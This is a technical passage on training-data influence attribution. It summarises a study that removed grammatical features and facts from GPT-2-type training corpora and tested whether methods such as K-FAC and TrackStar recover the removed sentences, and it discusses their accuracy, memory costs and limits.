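Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a certain grammatical feature or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. They then checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly among a sample of about 5 million.

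K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and comparing gradients without a Hessian was the weakest. For the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right feature for phrases such as "there are few", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A simple word-matching search found the right sentences for these pronouns every time. For facts, the best result was 35%.

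A low percentage doesn't always mean that the method failed. Many of the other highly ranked sentences had related grammar or mentioned one of the two names in a fact, and a model may learn from those too. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the model's accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the methods predict the effect of removing sentences, only whether they find the expected ones. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained with only one random seed.

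For the sample of 5 million sentences, a kernel matrix with one row per sentence would take 100 TB. This is possible in principle, since Adlam and colleagues solved a system with that many rows, but using one output per sentence would lose most of the curvature. A matrix with one margin per token for the full 5.6 billion tokens would take about 125 exabytes. Uncompressed K-FAC factors for a network the size of GPT-2 medium take about 5 GB, however long the corpus is.

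More memory alone would not make dual influence accurate here, because networks trained from scratch don't stay close to their initial linearization. Computing the kernel at the trained parameters would remove K-FAC's solver error, but not the errors from early stopping and retraining along a different path. MAGIC follows the actual training path, but each query would take about as much computation as pretraining the model again.
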